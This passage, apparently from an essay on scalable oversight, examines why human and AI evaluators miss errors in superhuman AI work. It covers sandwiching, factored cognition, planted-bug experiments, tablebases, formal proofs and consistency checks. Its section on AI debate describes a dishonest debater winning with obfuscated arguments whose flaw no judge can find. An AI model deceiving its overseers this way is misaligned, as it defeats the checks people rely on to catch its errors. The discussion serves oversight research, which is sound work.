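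This calculation assumes that the errors on the first list are no easier for the second checker to find than the other errors. If the work contains another 70 errors that neither checker can see, both lists stay the same and the estimate is still 30. When the work exceeds the ability of every available checker, we most want to know about the errors that none of them can see. Using AI models as checkers may not help if they were trained in similar ways and overlook the same errors.

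### When a changed verdict is a new mistake

Suppose evaluators have accepted 100 manuscripts, ten of which contain a serious error. After a lesson, they reread all 100 and reject six of the faulty manuscripts, along with 18 of the 90 sound ones. The lesson fixed six misses. But someone who doesn't know which manuscripts are faulty would see 24 changed verdicts and might count all 24 as misses due to missing knowledge, although there were only ten misses.

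When no one can confirm the errors, whatever kind of help makes evaluators most suspicious would seem to work best. If a page of reference material makes them reject more work and an extra hour doesn't, the page will seem to have helped them catch more of the errors they had missed, even if neither improved their judgement.

When experts can check the proofs, they can measure how often an AI judge's flagged errors are real. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two people with mathematical training reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI-written proofs, and confirmed 26. In one kind of false alarm, the judge compared a proof about square numbers with a human proof that also dealt with cubes, and marked the missing cubes as an error even though the proposition didn't mention them. A rate of 26 in 29 is good, but it comes from proofs that two people could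 check, and there's no reason to expect the same rate for proofs that nobody can check.

Evaluators can also wrongly change a verdict from "faulty" to "correct". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives an example involving a conjecture about two ways of describing the same algebraic objects. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof, and Codex, another OpenAI system, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error, and GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof again. Anyone relying on the three reviews alone would have concluded that the repair had worked.

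A changed verdict is easier to trust if the evaluator names the faulty step, because other people can then check that step. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the October release and being told that at least one of the prominent results was "a serious hallucination". That verdict may have been right, but the article quotes no step that a specialist could examine. One of her colleagues had found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible, but that isn't evidence that it was wrong either.

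### Knowledge that only the system has

Even if we knew that a manuscript contained an error and that a reader had missed it, we would have to teach her what she lacked to test whether missing knowledge was the cause. The gift-card reviewer could learn about race conditions from a textbook, but a reader of the October manuscripts may need ideas that exist only in those manuscripts. Xie searched them for what he calls instruments, meaning lemmas, constructions, inequalities and proof methods that might be new. If an instrument is new, a lesson on it would break the rule that a teacher could have written the lesson before seeing the work.

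The sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three withdrawn manuscripts, and with it a construction that the other two used. A reader who prepared for one of those two by studying the first would have learned the faulty construction as background knowledge, and would then have been less likely to question it. An experimenter would have recorded that she had received the relevant knowledge and still missed the error, and would have wrongly blamed her reasoning.

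Asking the model to explain itself carries the same risk, because a model that got a sign wrong in the proof may repeat the error in the explanation. The explanation might still persuade the reader, just as the reasoning behind wrong answers persuaded Tu and colleagues' weak judge.

A manager can give a reader another month even when no one can teach her the missing theory, so the manager can test whether limited reasoning caused the missed error but not whether missing knowledge did. If the month doesn't help, the manager may conclude by elimination that the reader lacked knowledge. But perhaps the reader needed a year, or needed both the month and the knowledge. If the month does help, the reader may have spent it working out the missing theory herself.

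### Sandwiching

Researchers who study scalable oversight can test people on work those people can't judge and still have the ground truth. In a 2021 essay, Ajeya Cotra proposed choosing tasks on which a model is more capable than some people but less capable than experts, so that it is "sandwiched" between the two groups. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model, or to train it to give them, without the experts' help. At the end, the experts judge how well the non-experts did. For example, people with no medical training could try to get good medical advice from a model, and doctors could then judge the results.

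Bowman and colleagues ran an early sandwiching experiment in 2022, in which people consulted a language model about hard questions. The question sets came with answer keys, so the researchers could tell whether a person who changed her mind had improved her answer. A sandwiching experiment therefore meets two of the conditions for finding the cause of a miss, because the researchers know where the errors are and which new verdicts are right. They can also write a proper lesson, since the experts know the subject, but they still have to make sure that the lesson doesn't change anything else.

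Experts can supply the ground truth for very difficult work if they have already done it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten research problems in mathematics by leading experts in their fields. At least two of the problems had been open for years before their authors solved them. Someone must still judge a model's proof, which may differ from the known solution, and OpenAI notes that this is hard without expert review.

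Once the experts are outmatched too, nobody can fill the expert role in a sandwiching experiment. OpenAI announced in October that it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists mathematically. Five physicists accepted the result in November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. A critic argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the result is weaker than OpenAI claimed, because the official description of the problem excludes this kind of existence proof. Experts can therefore still check, and dispute, whether a statement matches a problem, but a sandwiching experiment on the written proof would need them to judge its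 individual steps reliably.

Researchers can experiment where experts exist and extrapolate to cases where they don't. If the same kind of help works for schoolchildren judging students' work and for students judging professors' work, it may also work for professors judging an AI system. Such experiments seem to be reasonable evidence about which methods are promising, but they are weaker evidence about why evaluators miss errors, because they include only errors that some expert was able to recognise. Errors that no expert can recognise may have a different mix of causes.

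### Dividing the problem into small pieces

Someone who can't find out why evaluators miss errors still has to choose a remedy. One option is to divide the work into pieces small enough for a person to judge each one without knowing the whole. Ought, a research organisation, called the idea behind this approach "factored cognition". The hypothesis is that people can solve hard problems through many short pieces of work, each done by someone with little time and context. In effect, this assumes that enough short inferences can replace expertise.

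Arithmetic is a good case for factored cognition. A child who knows the multiplication tables can multiply two 20-digit numbers on paper, although nobody can hold the whole calculation in mind. Factored cognition also seems a sensible answer to limited working memory, because one person can write down a conclusion and pass it on. Alpöge's 17 million lines are a more extreme case. The part of Lean that checks a proof is a small program that applies basic logical rules step by step, and it works without any expertise in number theory.

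According to research on experts, they use learned patterns to decide which inferences to make, as well as to make them faster. Suppose a manager divides a gift-card program's twelve operations among twelve reviewers, and each finds that their operation works. The fault appears only when two requests overlap, so somebody has to assign the question "What happens if a second purchase reads the balance before the first one writes it?" Any of the twelve could probably answer it. But the manager will assign it only if she knows that requests can overlap, so dividing the work has moved the need for that knowledge from the reviewers to her.

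An evaluator could ask about every combination of pages. A 1,147-page proof, as long as the one for Yang–Mills theory, has 657,231 pairs of pages. At one minute per pair, checking them all for conflicts would take almost 11,000 hours and would still miss conflicts that involve three pages. The non-experts who attempted GPQA questions may have had similar difficulty choosing what to look up.

A supporter of factored cognition can answer that people can also divide the work of choosing the questions. Some could list ways programs fail, others could collect examples, and others could compare the program with each example. With enough people, this might rebuild much of what an expert knows. It works best for knowledge that somebody has written down. If an experienced reviewer can't explain what makes a piece of code look suspicious, it's hard to see which short question would replace her judgment.

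### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The AI system can also divide an argument into smaller steps. Nobody at Anthropic wrote 17 million lines by hand, and in a debate between AI systems, each side breaks its own argument into smaller claims for the judge. But steps in ordinary language are less strict than Lean's, which creates a problem that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 as obfuscated arguments.

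Suppose one debater presents a 1,000-step argument for a false conclusion. One step is wrong, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false and can say that the argument must contain a mistake, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. If the judge examines 20 steps at random, she has a 2% chance of including the flawed one, and even then she might not recognise the error.

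She might decide to distrust every long argument. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 1,000 steps of an argument are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. But a judge who rejected long arguments for this reason would also reject correct ones, probably including many of the October manuscripts.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate meant to prevent such arguments from winning. One side breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. Their proof that the method works assumes that the conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in those estimates. The 1,000-step argument violates this assumption, because raising the probability of each step from 99.9% to 100% raises the probability of the conclusion from 37% to 100%.

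If the judge accepts the false conclusion and nobody finds the flaw, nobody can determine why she missed it. The miss looks like a reasoning limit, because with time to examine all 1,000 steps she would eventually reach the wrong one. But she would catch the error only if she knew enough to recognize it, and nobody can tell whether she does without knowing which step is wrong. The sign error in the October release was easier in this respect because somebody located it within a day.

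### When checking is easier than producing

An optimist about oversight can object that evaluators don't need to match the system they check, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but they can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 in a minute with ordinary multiplication. If this is typical, people could still judge a system's work long after it surpasses what they can produce themselves.

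Checking an answer is easier than producing it when the answer contains its own test. Mathematicians can evaluate a construction or run a formal proof, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists several AI results that came with one or the other, but it adds that most mathematics written by models comes with neither. For the rest, a person has to read the argument, and checking may even take longer than producing. OpenAI estimates that the average October result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If all 4,000 attempts had taken that much, the total would be about 32 hours for each of the 372 problems. Major results usually need months or years of expert review, according to International Business Times. Checking may be easier when the same person does both, but here people are checking the work of a much faster system.

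Checking a reported error is often easy even when checking that work contains no errors is not, and an evaluator who approves work has to do the second. If somebody reports a race condition in the gift-card program, the reviewer can confirm it by sending two purchases at once in the harmful order. To confirm that there is no race condition, she has to rule out every order, and with ten requests there are about 2.4 quadrillion orders. If the program locks the balance, one short argument covers them all. Without a lock or some other simple reason why the program is safe, she learns little from finding nothing in an hour.

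Finally, the evaluator needs to know what counts as correct. Companies now want to use methods that worked in mathematics to prove that software has no faults, but Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify how the software should behave. A shop owner who has never heard of overlapping requests might specify only how a single purchase changes the balance. The gift-card program would then pass because the shop owner, rather than the reviewer, lacked the necessary knowledge.

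## Test tasks whose correct answers do not depend on human judgement

For some tasks, such as evaluating chess endings, researchers can get the right answer without asking an expert. When few pieces remain, a computer can start from every possible checkmate and work backwards, one move at a time, until it has determined whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play. The resulting database, called a tablebase, covers positions with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion in all. Some of the wins in it take over 500 moves, and some are in positions that players had believed to be drawn.

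A tablebase supplies ground truth even for problems that no expert can solve, which a sandwiching experiment can't do. It shows which moves were errors, but not why a player made them.

### Errors in 24 million endgame moves

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase to find errors in real chess games once no more than six pieces remained. They called a move a blunder if it worsened the result the player could force, for example by turning a win into a draw. Their main source was about 200 million amateur games from an internet chess server. After excluding lost positions, where no move can make the result worse, they had 24.6 million moves to judge.

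The study measured skill by the player's rating, and time by the seconds left on the clock in games where each player had three minutes for all their moves. Difficulty was the share of legal moves that were blunders. For example, a winning position with ten legal moves, eight of which give up the win, has a difficulty of 0.8.

Blunders increased with difficulty in a regular way. If β is the difficulty, players chose roughly as if each sound move were *c* times as likely as each blunder, which gives a blunder rate of

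β / (*c* − (*c* − 1)β).

The best value of *c* was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for a second group, the world's strongest tournament players. When half of the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the strongest players. When nine in ten are blunders, the rates are 38% and 8%.

Anderson and colleagues compared the three factors by using them to predict which moves were blunders. They took 600,000 moves, half of them blunders, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then made predictions within each of 25 common positions, where difficulty was the same for every player.

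| Information used | Correct across different positions | Correct within one position |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 75% | – |
| Ratings | 55% | 62% |
| Time left | 53% | 54% |
| Ratings and time left | – | 63% |

Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not raise the figure above 75%, but the study doesn't show that better reviewers and longer reviews would prevent few errors.

How well a factor predicts errors depends on how much it varies in the data, and the same is true of Lewontin's percentages of variance. Difficulty ranged from positions with only one bad move to positions with only one good one. The time remaining hardly affected the blunder rate when players had more than about ten seconds left. No player had more than three minutes, so the data can't show the effect of an extra hour.

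Players also decided how long to think. The moves they spent longer on were more often blunders, even among moves made in the same position. As with the residents in Norman's experiment, they probably spent longer because they found the decision hard.

Ratings can't separate knowledge from reasoning, even with a perfect estimate of the effect of skill, because a stronger player both knows more endings and looks further ahead. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, although they had a forced win and nothing to gain by delaying it. Perhaps they recognised a familiar method that fails in those positions, but game records can't confirm this.

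An experimenter could study why players miss errors by randomly giving them a lesson on rook endings, extra time, both or neither, and using the same tablebase as a perfect answer key. To apply the results to superhuman AI work, however, she would have to assume that people miss errors in proofs and programs for the same reasons as in chess endings. That is a large assumption, because the rules of chess fix every legal move and a course of lessons can cover much of what matters in a simple ending. Even in chess, the method works only for positions with at most seven pieces, because nobody has yet completed the tablebase for eight.

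### Planted errors

Where no such database exists, a researcher can insert an error into a piece of work, as Fox and Lijo did, so that she knows where it is. In an early experiment on AI critics at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python then reviewed programs that someone else had altered. They could run the code and consult manuals, and typically took about 50 minutes per program. A critic model from the GPT-4 family still caught far more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

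In this experiment, planted bugs were harder for people to find than natural ones, although a common objection is that planted errors are easier to find, perhaps because an altered line looks out of place. One likely reason is that the contractors had to check that a critic model missed each planted bug in at least one of three attempts. But the comparison included only natural bugs that a person had already caught, so it doesn't show whether planted bugs are easier to find than natural bugs that everyone missed.

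The difference between planted and natural errors matters if a team uses the planted ones to estimate how many natural ones it misses. Suppose its reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted bugs and also report 16 natural ones. If both kinds are equally likely to be caught, there were about 20 natural bugs and the reviewers missed four. If natural bugs are half as likely to be caught, there were about 40 and the reviewers missed 24.

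McAleese and colleagues also looked for natural errors that people had missed, by running the critic on answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who saw its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters did so in only 6%. The critic probably helped people notice real faults, but it also selected which answers they looked at again, and its critiques may have persuaded some of them to lower a rating even where there was no real fault. These answers had no planted bugs, so there was no independent record of which objections were right.

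The planted bugs showed that contractors had missed something, but not why. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that the reviews were short, followed by the contractors' lack of knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for instance) and then the difficulty of the bugs. They ranked these reasons by reading the contractors' critiques, much as Graber's team had read patients' records. But a review can also be short because the reviewer knows too little about a library to comment on it, in which case the first two reasons are hard to tell apart.

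Planting errors in superhuman work is harder, because whoever alters the work has to know that the change breaks it. Anyone can reverse a sign in a thousand-page proof, but the proof may still hold, or may have been wrong already. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert more natural errors, but researchers would then need a way to confirm that the inserted changes were errors.

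### Formal proofs

A proof checker such as Lean can sometimes show that an argument contains an error even when nobody can find it. If Lean accepts a proof that a claim is false, every written argument for the claim contains a mistake, however long the argument is and however few people can follow it. Researchers could ask evaluators to judge such arguments and randomly assign each evaluator either a lesson or more time. An evaluator who switched from accepting an argument to rejecting it would have moved to the right verdict.

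The researchers still wouldn't know which step was wrong, so they couldn't tell whether the evaluator had found the flaw or had merely become suspicious. Including arguments for claims that Lean has confirmed would help only partly, because a faulty argument can have a true conclusion.

Lean also checks only the formal statement, and somebody has to judge whether it matches what people intended. For example, a programmer might want to prove that a gift card's balance never falls below zero. She represents balances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 30 − 50 = 0. Lean will therefore confirm that the balance never falls below zero, even if the program sells a 50-euro item to a customer with 30 euros on her card.

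Every step of that derivation is correct, but a reviewer who accepts it as proof that customers can't overspend has missed an error, and her colleagues could disagree about why. She may not know how Lean subtracts natural numbers, or she may know but not have worked out what that means for this statement. Formal checking leaves the evaluator much less to check, since a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, but she can still miss an error in the statement for either reason.

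### Outcomes that arrive later

The shop learned about its gift-card fault from its accounts, some weeks after the reviewer approved the program. Waiting can supply ground truth for work that nobody could judge at the time, such as an AI system's forecasts. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out several limits to this approach. Nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known. A court that jails a suspect because a model predicts further crimes never learns whether he would have committed them. A prediction can also change the outcome, as when a forecast that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money.

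Reviewers' verdicts hide outcomes much as the court's decision does. Suppose a shop runs only the programs its reviewers approve. Out of 100 programs, ten are faulty, and the reviewers at first approve eight of them. After a lesson, they reject 60 programs, including all ten faulty ones. The shop's accounts now show no losses, so the lesson looks like a complete success, but the reviewers have also rejected 50 sound programs. The shop would have to run the rejected programs on a test copy to find that out.

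Randomly assigning lessons and time also works when outcomes are delayed, provided the experimenter assigns them before the reviews and waits for the outcomes. But a bad outcome doesn't always reveal the error. A player who loses a chess game after 60 moves doesn't learn from the result which move lost it. If a superhuman system's plan would take decades to succeed, or could do irreparable harm if it failed, people need to judge it before they see the outcome.

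### Contradictory verdicts

Fluri and colleagues proposed looking for contradictions between forecasts instead of waiting for outcomes. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must also give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although nobody can tell in advance which. The method works wherever people know how the correct answers to several questions must be related, even if they don't know the answers.

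"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. Rotating or reflecting a chess position can't change its value if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. Leela values positions from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. For 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, its values for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5. Its evaluations were also inconsistent before and after its own recommended moves. In one position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but 0% after Black played the move it recommended.

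Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6. This suggests that too little search helped cause many of the underlying errors, but it doesn't prove it, because a contradiction would also disappear if Leela gave both boards the same wrong value.

An experimenter could test a code reviewer similarly by giving her two versions of each program that differ only in variable names. If she approves one version and rejects the other, one of those verdicts is wrong. If this happens for 10 pairs out of 100, at least 10 of her 200 verdicts (5%) are wrong. Her true error rate could be much higher, and a reviewer who approves every program never contradicts herself. Help that only made reviewers more trusting would therefore look like an improvement.

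A change to the prompt can also reduce one kind of contradiction without improving overall judgement. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of questions. But serious contradictions between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Consistency checks require no answer key, so they are easier to extend to superhuman work than tablebases or planted errors are. But they expose only errors that break a rule people already know, and they can't show that an evaluator's revised verdict is more accurate than her original one.

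### Grandmasters taught by AlphaZero

The cause of an evaluator's missed error in superhuman work is hardest to find when the missing knowledge exists only inside the AI system. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether such knowledge can be taught. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

They began by searching AlphaZero's neural network for concepts. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered, and recorded the network's internal activity after each move as a list of numbers, *z*⁺ for the chosen line and *z*⁻ for the worse one. They then looked for a second list, *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

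*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every move. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so *v* picks out something that is more present in the lines AlphaZero chose. Schut and colleagues kept the concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then each solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They spent an hour studying AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles before solving new puzzles on the same concepts.

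| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together, some of the best players in the world solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. So a machine seems to have supplied something they lacked, and researchers could measure the improvement.

It's less clear that the players had lacked knowledge. In the journal version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) use "superhuman knowledge" to cover both new knowledge and new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop. Grandmasters know that idea well, but here the pawn move weakened the black king just enough to make a queen sacrifice work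 four moves later. One grandmaster moved the bishop straight to the square where AlphaZero later retreated it. That player may not have known a relevant pattern, or may not have calculated far enough to see the sacrifice.

The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues chose positions where a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero preferred a different move, so the natural move was probably often wrong. A grandmaster who noticed this while studying the answers could have improved just by distrusting his first idea. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. A comparison group that spent the hour on AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts would have helped rule out both explanations, much as the two kinds of training did in the Brazilian trial.

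A more basic difficulty is that the grandmasters were taught using AlphaZero's moves, and their answers then counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's moves. If AlphaZero had been a weak player, the same scores could have meant that the grandmasters had learned to copy its mistakes. The main reason to reject that explanation is that programs like AlphaZero had long been beating the best human players, and the rules of chess determine who wins a game. Schut and colleagues also had AlphaZero play out each position against itself and dropped those where the results disagreed with its estimate. That is a weaker check, because an error that AlphaZero makes for both sides could pass it.

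A chess engine that is strong over whole games can still choose a wrong move. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, recommended the losing move in the master-level game. Some puzzles also had several good answers. One grandmaster objected that AlphaZero's move was only one of many that led to a draw, and the worst in practice because it gave the opponent no chance to go wrong. A player who chose another drawing move got no credit, although Anderson and colleagues would not have called that move a blunder.

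Researchers could avoid this by using a different chess program to evaluate the moves, or by using positions from a tablebase. Schut and colleagues removed tablebase positions because they considered them too trivial for grandmasters, but a tablebase also contains wins that no grandmaster could find.

According to the journal version, such knowledge is easier to test in chess than at the frontiers of science or medicine. Mathematicians who spent an hour with a model's explanations of one of the October manuscripts might well agree with the model more often afterwards. But without a formal proof or some other independent standard, nobody could tell whether they had learned the model's theory or its errors.
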